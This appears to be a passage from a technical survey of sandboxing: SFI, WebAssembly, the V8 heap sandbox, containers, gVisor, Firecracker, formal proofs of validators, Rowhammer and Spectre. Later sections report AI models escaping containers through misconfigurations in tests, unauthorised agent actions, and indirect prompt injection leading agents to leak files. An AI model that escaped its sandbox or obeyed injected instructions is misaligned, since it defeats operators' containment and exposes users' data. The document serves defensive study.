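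The validator had fewer than 600 C statements, few enough for people to review thoroughly, but early tests with random instructions and altered programs exposed critical defects in the implementation. Google fixed them and later invited outsiders to attack the system in a contest. Native Client is no longer in the browser. Bawa (2025) reported in *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that its final deprecation in Chrome 139 allowed Google to delete a good deal of old code.

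### WebAssembly

Web pages that need fast compiled code now use WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that every major browser supports. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) describes WebAssembly as one of the most widely used forms of SFI. Developers compile a program from a language such as C++ into WebAssembly, and a runtime on the user's computer translates it into instructions for the processor.

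A WebAssembly program has a linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. It refers to a byte by its index, which is 32 bits in the usual version, rather than by an ordinary memory address. The runtime adds the index to the block's starting address. An instruction can also add a fixed offset of up to 32 bits, so the sum of the index and offset is always below 2³³, or 8 GiB.

On a 64-bit computer, a runtime can reserve slightly more than 8 GiB of addresses for each program and attach real memory only to the part in use. The rest is a guard region. If the program reads or writes there, the processor raises a fault and the runtime stops the program. The runtime can therefore leave out most bounds checks and still confine reads and writes. A newer version of WebAssembly with 64-bit indices can reach addresses beyond the guard region, so it generally needs the checks.

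Jumps are also more restricted than in Native Client. A program can branch only within a function, to places that the format allows. Return addresses are stored outside the linear memory. To call a function chosen at run time, the program gives an index into a table and the type of function it expects. The runtime stops the program if the index is too large or if the function's inputs or outputs don't match that type.

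WebAssembly has no instruction for making a system call. A module can affect the outside world only through what its host shares with it, and the only outside functions it can call are its imports. It therefore cannot open a file unless the host supplies a function for doing so. If that function opens any file by name, the module can use it to read the tax returns without breaking SFI.

The runtime checks a WebAssembly program before compiling it to machine code, whereas Native Client's validator checked the final machine code. A compiler bug can therefore break the isolation of a WebAssembly program that has passed every check, so the compiler is part of the trusted computing base.

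Such mistakes have occurred in Cranelift, the compiler in the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime. In two cases, it got the arithmetic wrong when compiling valid WebAssembly code. One bug, which its developers disclosed in 2021, could make the compiled code treat a large positive number as negative, so a program could reach memory before the start of its block. Another, disclosed in 2023 as CVE-2023-26489, made some address calculations produce 35-bit results instead of 33-bit ones, so a program could reach beyond the guard region and read or write memory that belonged to the host or to another program.

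A host could catch errors like these by validating the compiler's output, which would remove the compiler from the trusted computing base again. Browsers generally don't do this for WebAssembly and rely on testing the compiler instead.

### Confining libraries in Firefox

WebAssembly can also confine parts of the browser itself. Firefox uses third-party C and C++ libraries to read fonts, XML and audio. Running each library in its own process would be slow and make the browser more complicated, so Mozilla uses RLBox, a framework that runs a library in a WebAssembly sandbox inside the Firefox process. Mozilla translates the library to WebAssembly and then to C when it builds the browser, so the user's computer runs ordinary machine code with the sandbox's restrictions built in.

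Suppose the newspaper's page includes a malicious font that takes over the font library. The attacker can then change the library's memory, but not the rest of the renderer's. They can still make the library return false results, such as a length far greater than that of the actual data. RLBox therefore marks every value from the library as tainted, and Firefox's code will not compile if it uses such a value without first checking or explicitly accepting it. But the compiler can't verify that the programmer wrote the right check.

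This approach suits a library that receives a file and returns a result. According to Bars and colleagues, a JavaScript engine is too closely connected with the rest of the browser to be separated from it in the same way.

### The V8 heap sandbox

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is one of the parts of the browser that most need confinement. In *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), V8's developers reported that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with a memory corruption vulnerability in a renderer, and that 60% of those vulnerabilities were in V8.

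Many of V8's vulnerabilities come from logic errors in a compiler. V8 translates frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the page is running, and leaves out checks that seem redundant. For instance, it may omit a check on an array because the program has just used the same position. If the page's code has shortened the array since then, the next write lands outside it. Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language would not help, because a compiler with no memory errors of its own can still produce unsafe machine code.

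V8's developers therefore assume that an attacker will corrupt V8's heap, where it keeps JavaScript objects, and they try to contain the damage. Groß (2026), in *The V8 Sandbox*, describes this as a change of goal from compiler correctness to runtime containment. The V8 heap sandbox usually reserves a region of one tebibyte (2⁴⁰ bytes) and places most JavaScript objects there. It resembles SFI, but it works mostly by changing how objects refer to one another.

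Before this change, an array object could refer to its data with a pointer, which is a full memory address. An attacker who overwrote the pointer could make V8 read or write anywhere in the process. V8 now stores a 40-bit offset from the start of the region. In an example from a V8 design document, the region starts at 0xa38d00000000 and the data is at 0xa44d667df000, so the offset is 0xc0667df000. An attacker can still change the offset, but every 40-bit value leads to an address inside the region.

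Offsets cannot refer to objects outside the region, such as those that the rest of the browser manages. V8 instead stores an index into a table of pointers for these objects, as saelo (2022) explained in *V8 Sandbox*. The table is outside the region, so an attacker can change the index but not the addresses in the table. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), a set of slides for a talk at the OffensiveCon security conference, shows separate tables for browser objects, machine code and other trusted data. Some tables also record each object's type, so V8 can detect an attempt to substitute one kind of object for another.

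Attackers can still exploit array lengths and indices, because these are numbers they can change. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that the largest 32-bit index into an array of eight-byte numbers reaches 32 GiB. V8 therefore normally puts guard regions of that size around the sandbox.

The extra steps slow typical workloads by about 1% or less. But the V8 heap sandbox is designed only to prevent harmful writes. According to its readme, the developers assume that an attacker can read memory outside the region, for instance through a hardware side channel. The sandbox therefore cannot replace Site Isolation, which keeps the bank's balance out of the advertisement's process.

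### Trusted code that reads hostile data

V8's trusted code constantly has to work with objects in the region, any of which an attacker may have altered. V8's developers give the example of a function that lists an object's properties. It reserves space outside the region for the total number of properties, then copies in only those of one kind. There can't normally be more of one kind than there are in total, so the programmer saw no need for a check. But both numbers are stored in the region, and an attacker who changes one can make the function write past the end of the list, into memory that the sandbox should protect.

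Bars and colleagues built a tool, SbxBrk, to look for such mistakes. It finds where trusted code reads from the region and changes the values as they are read, as an attacker with full control of the region could. It then checks for memory corruption outside the region, and favours changes that make V8 run code that has not yet been tested. The tool found 19 security bugs, including buffer overflows, use-after-frees, and double fetches, in which trusted code checks a value and then reads it again after another thread may have changed it.

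All 19 broke the sandbox's rules, though an attacker would first have needed another bug to gain control of the region. The sandbox still had many flaws when Bars and colleagues tested it, but the result doesn't show how many remain. V8's developers had argued in 2024 that such flaws should be easier to eliminate than bugs in the compiler. Nearly all the flaws known at the time were simple errors, such as a missing bounds check, which memory-safe languages and existing defences can prevent.

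### The V8 heap sandbox in 2025 and 2026

Chrome has enabled the V8 heap sandbox by default on 64-bit systems since about 2022, when it was still incomplete. In 2024 Google began paying rewards for escapes from it. V8's developers compared the version in Chrome 123 to a beta release and said they still had issues to resolve before it became a strong security boundary.

According to Bawa's summary, by mid-2025 the V8 team was fixing escapes as people discovered them, and most involved known problems in older code. The team also had a working prototype that used hardware support, which could let the processor block access to memory outside the sandbox while untrusted code is running. The boundary would then depend less on every software check being right.

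Bawa (2026) reported in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team had reduced the number of known issues and built a verifier for bytecode, the intermediate instructions that V8 runs before it compiles a function to machine code. The verifier ensures that running approved bytecode can't corrupt memory outside the sandbox. The team planned to ship it later, and only where it would not slow the browser too much. In January 2026, Groß still listed hardware support and code validation as future improvements.

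Cloudflare, which runs many customers' JavaScript programs in the same process on its servers, has also adopted the sandbox. An escape could expose one customer's data to another. Corry and Gupta write that Cloudflare gives each program its own 8 GiB sandbox. There isn't enough address space for a 32 GiB guard region around each one, so Cloudflare uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and blocks access to those with the wrong label.

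Cloudflare assigns the 12 or so available keys in rotation, so that no two sandboxes within 32 GiB of each other share a key and an out-of-bounds array index always hits a forbidden area. If it assigned them at random, about 92% of attempts to reach another customer's memory would fail. The keys also block reads, which the V8 heap sandbox alone does not guarantee. But they do not stop an attacker who can already run arbitrary machine code, because that code could turn them off.

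### When one check is missing

The four designs place their checks in different parts of the system, which affects their speed and how easily a mistake lets code escape.

| Design | Cost of crossing the boundary | Software that must be correct | Effect of one missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFI by Wahbe and colleagues | About 11 times an ordinary function call | Validator and trusted entry routines | The validator should reject the module before it runs |
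| Native Client | Slightly more than a simple system call | Validator and trusted runtime | The validator should reject the module, and the outer sandbox remains if it doesn't |
| WebAssembly | Often close to an ordinary function call | Compiler, runtime and imported functions | The program may reach its host's memory |
| V8 heap sandbox | About one extra memory read for each table lookup | All trusted code that uses data from the region | An attacker may corrupt the rest of the renderer's memory |

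A validator can catch a missing address correction because the same rule applies to every write and every jump. A bad instruction would get through only if the compiler and the validator had matching bugs, whereas in WebAssembly a single compiler bug can be enough.

No comparably simple rule covers V8's trusted code. In the property list example, the missing check depends on what the two numbers mean, so a tool that looked only at the form of the instructions would not detect the problem. V8's programmers have to find every such case in a large body of code that they originally wrote assuming the heap was intact.

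An attacker who escapes from the V8 heap sandbox is still in the renderer process, and must get past the operating system's restrictions and the browser process's checks to reach the tax returns. A server that runs several customers' programs in one process has no such boundary between them, so a single flaw in the SFI layer may let an attacker reach another customer's data.

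## How containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines differ

Companies that run many customers' programs on one server often separate them with the operating system or with virtual machines. Suppose a stranger's program runs on the same Linux server as a shop's order-processing program, which keeps its orders in /data/orders.csv. If the stranger's program tries to open a file with that name, it should get its own file or an error, never the shop's orders. The strength of that separation depends largely on which kernel handles the request.

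### Containers

A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the system but share the kernel of the host, the computer outside the sandbox. When the stranger's program makes the system call to open /data/orders.csv, the call goes to the host kernel. If the container has a system-call filter, such as the seccomp-BPF filter on Chrome's Linux renderers, the kernel runs the filter on the call. The filter can check which call the program is making but not the file name, because the program passes only the name's memory address. The filter can therefore block the program from opening any file at all, but it can't block one particular file and allow the rest.

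The kernel then looks up the name in the container's mount namespace, which is the container's private view of the file system. In this view, the directory /data holds only the stranger's files. The shop's directory has no name there, so the program has no ordinary way to refer to it.

The kernel also checks whether the program may open the file it has found. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator, into a few dozen capabilities, such as the right to ignore file permissions. A container normally has only some of these, even if its program runs as root. If the checks succeed, the kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads and writes.

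The host kernel carries out all of these checks, so an attacker who can reach a flaw in it may be able to bypass them all. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products for running AI-written code. In Daytona, the one that used ordinary containers, the kernel version string inside the container was identical to the host's. A kernel flaw that any program can trigger will therefore usually work from inside such a container too, unless the filter or a missing capability prevents it.

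### Settings that remove a container's protection

A container's protection comes from several separate settings. An administrator can turn off most of them, and the program will still have its own file tree and appear in the usual tools as a container. The CRA Guide, an online security guide, warns that containers are very easy to misconfigure and recommends thinking of them as process sandboxes, not as lightweight virtual machines.

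*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) lists several common mistakes in setting up containers. One is running the container in privileged mode, which restores most of root's powers and gives the program access to the host's devices. Another is letting the program write to a host directory, which may hold files that trusted programs rely on. A third is giving it access to the control interface of Docker, a widely used container system. Docker's background service normally has root's powers on the host, so a program that can give it commands effectively has them too. None of these mistakes involves a kernel flaw, and AI models reliably escaped through them in the paper's tests.

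Containers also differ in their defaults. Unless a container has its own user namespace, root inside it is the same user as root on the host, though with fewer capabilities. A user namespace can map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host. According to iVision, a security company, the container system LXC recommends this mapping as the main precaution, while Docker recommends running the program as an ordinary user and using a user namespace only if that is impossible. The system-call filter may also be missing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no filter on any of the 15 threads they checked in Daytona's default installation.

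### gVisor, a user-space kernel

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles a confined program's system calls, so that few of them reach the host kernel. gVisor is an open-source example. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in the memory-safe language Go. When the stranger's program tries to open /data/orders.csv, gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks up the name in its own version of the file system.

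The Sentry can answer some calls by itself. If a program requests its own process ID, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table of the sandbox's processes, which don't exist as separate processes on the host. Other calls involve files on the host's disk. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a companion process, the Gofer, manages the sandbox's files and gives the Sentry file descriptors for them. The Sentry can then read and write the files through these descriptors, even though its own view of the host's file system is empty. An option called directfs lets the Sentry open files itself, which involves the Gofer less but gives the Sentry more rights.

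The Sentry never passes a program's system call on to the host. When the program reads from a file, the Sentry may have to make its own read call, but the program does not control the details of that call.

An attacker who wants to take over the host therefore usually has to exploit the Sentry first. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most memory errors, and its developers keep the unavoidable unsafe code in specially named files so that reviewers can find it. Linux also restricts the Sentry with namespaces and a system-call filter, which an attacker who exploits the Sentry still has to get past. On Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test machine, the filter allowed 84 system calls. By default, it blocks calls that would start another program on the host or connect to a network address.

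gVisor's developers conclude that an attacker must exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. That describes an attack on the whole host. Someone who takes over only the Sentry already has access to every file and network connection that the operator gave the sandbox, which may be all they want.

Dirty COW, a Linux kernel flaw made public in 2016, let an ordinary program gain control of memory that belonged to the system. It was a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of several operations. A program in a container could reach the faulty code through system calls. In gVisor, those calls go to the Sentry, whose separately written code is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

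Attackers can exploit some flaws without making a system call. Researchers disclosed one of these, the POPSS flaw, in 2018. It involved how operating systems handle certain processor events, and an attacker needed only to run machine code to exploit it. The flaw also affected Xen, a system for running virtual machines. gVisor depends on fixes in the host for flaws of this kind.

### Firecracker, a microVM

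A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the design that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for serverless computing, in which customers supply programs and the provider runs them on demand.

In a virtual machine, the stranger's program runs on a complete Linux kernel called the guest kernel. When the program opens /data/orders.csv, the guest kernel handles the call and looks up the name on a virtual disk. If the data it needs is already in the guest's memory, the host has nothing to do.

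Otherwise, the guest kernel writes a request for numbered disk blocks into memory that it shares with Firecracker, which runs as an ordinary process on the host. It then notifies Firecracker, which causes a VM exit, in which the processor stops running the guest's code and switches to KVM, the part of the host kernel that manages virtual machines. Firecracker reads the blocks from a host file that holds the whole virtual disk. The request contains block numbers, not the name orders.csv, and the shop's orders are on a different virtual disk.

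An attacker might use a flaw like Dirty COW to take over an outdated guest kernel, but they would still be inside a virtual machine that held only their own program. To escape, they would need a flaw in Firecracker's virtual devices or in KVM.

Firecracker's developers kept it small to make such flaws less likely. An early version had around 50,000 lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, while QEMU, which supports many more devices, had well over a million lines of C. Firecracker also runs under a system-call filter, which allowed 55 calls on Andronchik and Lokhmakov's machine, so an attacker who takes over the Firecracker process will usually need another flaw to take over the host. KVM has no such second barrier because it is part of the host kernel, so a single serious flaw in KVM could be enough to take over the host.

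### Whether virtualisation is stronger

MITRE, an American non-profit that works on computer security, says containers generally provide weaker isolation than virtualisation. It reasons that an operating-system kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

gVisor's developers agree in part, and call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". But they also argue that using virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system more secure. The code that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and some of it may run in the host kernel. The rest often runs in a process that has no sandbox of its own, so one flaw may give an attacker wide access. Although gVisor's developers have an interest in this comparison, the argument is sound. It applies less to Firecracker, which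 has few devices and a restricted process, than to a general-purpose virtual machine with many devices and no sandbox around the code that imitates them.

### Start-up time, memory and compatibility

Starting a container mostly means starting ordinary processes with extra restrictions. A container has no second kernel to boot or keep in memory, and most Linux software runs in it unchanged as long as the filter allows the system calls it needs. According to Marchand and colleagues, many open-source AI agents and local developer tools use Docker containers for their performance and compatibility, while the largest providers typically use microVMs or user-space kernels.

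gVisor doesn't boot a second Linux kernel either, and it can claim memory from the host and return it as a program's needs change. But intercepting system calls takes time, so programs that make many of them tend to slow down most. The Sentry also leaves many operations to the host. A guest kernel in a virtual machine can keep its own copy of recently read files, which often makes later reads faster but may duplicate data that the host already has in memory.

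Compatibility is a larger problem for gVisor, because a program cannot use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the Sentry rejected calls to set up io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output. gVisor's developers deliberately leave out some specialised features, because each would add code that an attacker could exploit.

Firecracker runs a real Linux kernel, so it avoids most of these gaps, but that kernel takes time to boot. The Firecracker process starts in around 12 milliseconds on one type of AWS server, and the guest needs up to 125 milliseconds more to start its first program. To boot this quickly, the guest uses an uncompressed kernel without optional modules and skips the usual start-up firmware. Support for older devices would add about 900 milliseconds.

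The Firecracker process uses less than 5 MB of memory on top of the guest's own. For a virtual machine with 128 MB, that adds at most about 4%, although the guest kernel also takes up part of the 128 MB. Disk access was slow in the 2020 version, which processed requests one at a time. The test server's hardware could handle 340,000 small disk operations a second, but Firecracker achieved far fewer.

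### Combining the designs

Operators can put one design inside another. To test AI models safely, Marchand and colleagues ran each model's commands in a container inside a virtual machine and put a target file in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escaped from the container could read the file but was still confined to the virtual machine.

AWS introduced a similar combination in November with Nitro Sandboxes, which give containers their own virtual-machine boundary (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security Boundary*). Docker's cloud sandboxes for AI agents that write code also use virtualisation, in the form of microVMs (InfoQ, 2026, *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud*).

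A container running inside a virtual machine can still protect other things in that machine, such as the operator's monitoring software and passwords. It can also make the virtual machine's boundary harder to attack. An ordinary program in the guest usually cannot send malformed requests directly to a virtual device, so an attacker first has to take over the guest kernel. A container with a strict system-call filter exposes less of that kernel to attack.

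gVisor can also serve as the inner layer. Its default method of intercepting system calls doesn't require virtualisation hardware, so it works well inside a rented virtual machine. Firecracker would need that machine to support nested virtualisation, which lets one virtual machine run another.

The benefit depends on which workloads share the outer layer. If the cloud company puts the shop's container and the stranger's container in the same virtual machine, a flaw in the guest kernel may let the stranger read the shop's orders, even though the virtual machine still protects the host.

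The benefit of combining layers also depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that one attacker in 100 can defeat the container, one in 100 can defeat the virtual machine, and neither ability makes the other more likely. Only one attacker in 10,000 can defeat both. But if one attacker in 200 knows of a processor flaw that bypasses both layers, the share who can get through rises to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001, or about one in 196. The second layer still helps against other attacks, but adding more layers with the same weakness would hardly reduce that share.

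### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends several layers of isolation for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency published this interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Formal guidance will eventually replace it.

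Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a scale for isolating an agent's computing, from running alongside other work without isolation to running on dedicated hardware, with containers, gVisor and microVMs in between. The NCSC wants several layers because an agent might discover and exploit a vulnerability or a badly chosen setting. It also advises organisations to check their configurations regularly, which could reveal a container running in privileged mode.

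*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from an NVIDIA team that tests AI systems by attacking them, recommends virtualisation, such as a microVM, to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. Its mandatory controls are to block connections to arbitrary network addresses, changes to files outside the agent's workspace, and changes to configuration files, so virtualisation is not among them. The team's main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A model that follows such instructions could send private files over an open network connection without exploiting any kernel.

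The NCSC likewise advises operators to deny network access by default and allow only the connections an agent needs. For particularly risky work, it considers the most robust option to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. A microVM will not stop the stranger's program from using a password for the shop's database if the operator has given it one.

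## What formal proofs guarantee and what hardware attacks break

An SFI validator has to reject every program that could leave its region, including programs that nobody has written yet. To prove that it does, researchers state a theorem about a machine model, a formal description of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. Let *s₀* be any state in which the host has correctly loaded program *p* and is about to start it, and let *s₀* ⇝ *s* mean that the model can get from *s₀* to *s* in some number of steps. The theorem is then

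if validator(*p*) = accept and *s₀* ⇝ *s*, then the next step from *s* stays within *p*'s region or leaves by a permitted exit.

The usual proof is by induction on the number of steps. Researchers choose an invariant, a condition on the registers and memory such as "the next instruction is one that the validator has checked". They show that the invariant holds at the start, and that any accepted instruction, run in a state where the invariant holds, does nothing forbidden and leads to another state where it holds.

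The theorem covers only programs that the validator accepts, so a validator that rejected everything would satisfy it. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether theirs accepts useful programs. The theorem also doesn't cover what the host's trusted code does after the program leaves the sandbox through a permitted exit.

### Proofs about validators

McCamant and Morrisett believed that theirs was the first machine-checked proof for an SFI technique. They wrote it in ACL2, which checks proofs about models written in a form of the programming language Lisp. They proved that an accepted program never makes an unsafe write or jump, however many steps it runs, as long as one register points into the data region at the start. The other registers can contain anything. The proof took less than two months, although the person who wrote it had never used a proof assistant before. It has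 about 2,400 lines, but a reader who trusts ACL2 needs to check only the roughly 500 that describe the model and state the theorem.

The model covered only 12 instruction forms, and the validator in the proof was a simplified version of the real one. Kroll and Dean later found several bugs in the real tool's decoder, which works out which instruction a group of bytes represents. In one case the tool accepted a jump through a register that had passed only the check for data addresses. These bugs did not disprove the theorem, because it applied only to the simplified validator.

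In 2012, *RockSalt*, by Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, closed much of this gap for Native Client. Its x86 model could decode more than 130 instructions and described the behaviour of more than 70. The validator recognises permitted instructions using tables that the team generated with the proof assistant Coq and proved correct. The team also proved that, for every accepted program, the segment limits never change and the code in memory stays the same as the code the validator checked.

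Computed jumps were the hard case. One instruction corrects the address and the next one jumps to it, so the program is briefly at a point between them where no other jump may land. Morrisett and colleagues therefore proved that the program always returns to a permitted jump target within two steps.

They found an error in their own model while attempting the proof. They could not show that every sequence of bytes has at most one meaning, because the model had a single wrong bit in a rarely used form of the MOV instruction. They had also compared the model with a real processor on more than 10 million instructions from randomly generated programs, but this missed the error because compilers almost never produce that form. After the proof was complete, uwplse's *SaltShaker*, a tool that compares the model with a separate description of x86, checked over 15,000 instruction variants and found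 seven more bugs, which the developers fixed.

Morrisett and colleagues also translated the validator from Coq into C by hand so that it would fit into Native Client. Anyone who uses the C version has to trust the C compiler and the translation, which is under 100 lines long. The C version always gave the same result as Google's validator in tests on more than two thousand generated programs. On a very large program, it took 0.24 seconds and Google's took 0.90. The model behind the proof had no floating-point instructions. It also had only one thread, so it could not have revealed the race between threads that is the reason the ordinary return instruction is forbidden in Native Client.

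WebAssembly is harder to validate because compilers move or remove safety checks to make programs faster. Johnson, Thien and colleagues presented VeriWasm, a validator for machine code produced by the WebAssembly compiler Lucet, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"). For each function, VeriWasm records what it can infer about every register, for example that its value is below 2³². It accepts a memory access only if these facts guarantee that the address is in the program's memory or a guard region.

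Johnson and colleagues proved in Coq that this analysis never accepts an unsafe program. While writing the proof, they found they had left out four checks, and any one of these omissions would have made the validator unsound. For example, VeriWasm relied on functions preserving certain registers without checking that they did, and a hostile function need not preserve them. The finished tool detected all 11 bugs in a collection from earlier SFI systems and Lucet. It also accepted all 119 real modules in their tests, including 103 from Fastly, a company that runs many customers' WebAssembly programs in one process. The median check took 1.7 seconds, which is fast enough for a nightly build but too slow for a browser loading a page.

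The proof covered programs in a simplified language of 19 instructions. Johnson and colleagues did not verify the disassembler, the translation from x86 into that language, or the runtime that provides system calls.

VeriWasm missed a real sandbox escape caused by a sign error in Cranelift, which Cranelift's developers disclosed in 2021. An index of 2³¹, read as a signed 32-bit number, becomes −2³¹, so the flaw could reach up to 2 GiB before the start of the program's memory, according to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2021-32629*. In *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) attribute the miss to VeriWasm's specification, which did not model signed numbers properly. Fastly's advisory, *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module*, applied to customers who had uploaded modules between 8 March and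 22 April 2021.

Bosamiya and colleagues instead proved the safety of a compiler, vWasm, which turns any WebAssembly program, however malicious, into machine code that stays in its sandbox. A compiler's author can choose to produce only a few simple kinds of instruction, so the proof's model of the machine can be much smaller than the one needed for a validator that checks another compiler's output. Programs compiled with vWasm run faster than interpreted ones but slower than those from ordinary compilers. The proof would not protect anyone if the specification were wrong. Bosamiya and colleagues recommend using both a verified compiler and a validator where possible.

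In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) made the proof almost automatic by simplifying the validator. They worked on Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), an SFI system for ARM64 processors that gives each program a 4 GiB region. LFI's validator is just a list of allowed instructions, which a program may use in any order, so if every allowed instruction preserves the invariant by itself, every accepted program is safe.

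An ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the validator on all of them. For each one it accepted, they used a solver to search for a starting state that satisfies the invariant but leads to a forbidden access. They wrote only about 20 lines by hand, to state the invariant. The check took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two versions and found no bugs in the validator. It revealed gaps in LFI's written specification, such as missing details about how programs call the runtime.

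Earlier versions of LFI were unsound because some allowed instructions changed registers in ways the developers had not expected. An exhaustive check is well suited to finding such mistakes, but it still relies on ARM's formal description of the processor, the tools that interpret it, and the runtime, which in the version described here must keep 4 GiB of addresses unmapped on each side of the region. Sotoudeh and Yedidia also removed some of the description's code for atomic instructions, which coordinate threads, because their tools could not handle it and they were not studying races.

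### Proofs about whole programs

Two proofs from 2026 cover far more code, largely because AI agents wrote them. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The result matters because process isolation always depends on a kernel. The kernel has only 8,725 machine instructions, but the proof is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days. The proof assumes that its model of the processor, memory and devices is correct.

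In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) verified a small JavaScript engine that, like V8, has a built-in compiler. He proved that no JavaScript program can crash the engine. In his model, a crash includes accessing unmapped memory, running data as code and making a malformed system call. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled engine, so it doesn't depend on the C compiler being correct. Guided by Ebner, AI agents wrote the engine's 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks.

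The engine supports only part of JavaScript, and the theorem alone doesn't rule out writing to the wrong object within memory the program is allowed to write to, though the invariants used in the proof do. The first version of the machine model left out the processor's instruction cache, which can hold old code after a program has written new code to the same place. It also wrongly assumed that Linux would never assign memory above a certain address. The proof succeeded anyway because the engine made the same two mistakes.

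Ebner found the problems in minutes by asking an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions. Once he corrected the machine model, the proof failed at the code that needed changing. He concluded that the trusted assumptions, which a proof assistant can't check, deserve as much review as the code.

### Rowhammer and code that changes after the check

Ebner could correct his model because the missing behaviour was documented. But memory chips can fail in ways that no description of an instruction set includes. A chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that a program can disturb a neighbouring row by repeatedly reading the same rows, changing bits it has no permission to write. They produced these errors, now known as Rowhammer, in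 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

Seaborn and Dullien of Google used this effect to escape from Native Client, as they described in *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015). Their module passed the validator, and bits then flipped in its code. Some of the flips turned a safe jump into an unsafe one, which let the module run instructions that the validator had not checked and make system calls directly. RockSalt's theorem would not have prevented this, because its proof that the code never changes assumes that memory changes only when an instruction writes to it.

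Process isolation depends on the same assumption. In a second attack, Seaborn and Dullien flipped bits in the tables that record which memory belongs to which process, which gave an ordinary Linux process access to all of the computer's memory. They found bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested.

Google responded by changing Native Client's validator to reject an instruction that removes data from the processor's cache, which the attack had used to reach the memory chip quickly enough. This blocked that version of the attack, but the memory was still vulnerable. Later in 2015, Gruss, Maurice and Mangard showed in *Rowhammer.js* that JavaScript could cause bit flips without the instruction. Manufacturers then added circuits that refresh memory rows at risk, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them. In the *Phoenix* attack of 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in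 all 15 DDR5 modules it tested, all made by SK Hynix.

Better memory is the main remedy, because an SFI validator cannot stop code from changing after it has been checked. A host could recheck the code periodically, but an attacker might need only a moment between two checks.

### Running ahead on a guess

Transient execution can leak data even when every instruction and every bit in memory is correct. Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of times longer than adding two numbers. If a program has to compare an index with an array's length before using the index, and the length hasn't arrived from memory yet, the processor predicts the result from earlier outcomes and continues executing instead of waiting.

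If the prediction was right, the processor has saved time. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results, so the registers and memory look as though the extra instructions had never run. But any data those instructions loaded into the cache, a small, fast memory near the processor, stays there. Later access to that data is faster, and the program can measure the difference to learn something about what the discarded instructions did.

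Suppose an advertisement's program tries to read an element far beyond the end of its array. The bounds check will block the read, but the processor may already have read whatever is at that address, such as part of a password, and used it to determine which data to load next. That load leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the password. Kocher, Horn and colleagues described this kind of attack in *Spectre Attacks* (published in 2019, after its disclosure in January 2018) and demonstrated it in JavaScript running in Chrome.

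This does not contradict the theorems about validators, because they cover the states that a program reaches in the machine model, and those states do not include work the processor discards. Bosamiya and colleagues explicitly exclude transient execution, side channels and Rowhammer from their threat model. But a reader may take "never reads outside its region" to mean the stronger claim "never learns what is outside its region".

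Address correction like that introduced by Wahbe and colleagues holds up better than a bounds check. The AND instruction calculates the address that the next instruction uses, so the processor has no yes-or-no result to predict. But processors also predict where computed jumps will go, and a wrong prediction may make them briefly run code that skips the correction. Protecting every check and jump would slow programs down, and researchers keep finding new kinds of prediction.

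After trying many defences, V8 developers McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues argued in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that on current hardware a programming language cannot keep secrets from code in the same process. Browsers therefore moved other sites' secrets into separate processes, where code that runs past a bounds check cannot reach them.

Attacks within a single process still worked three years after the disclosure. In March 2021, Röttger and Janc of Google published a demonstration in which a web page read its own renderer's memory at about 1 kB per second in Chrome 88 on a laptop with an Intel processor.

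### Testing the browser's process boundary

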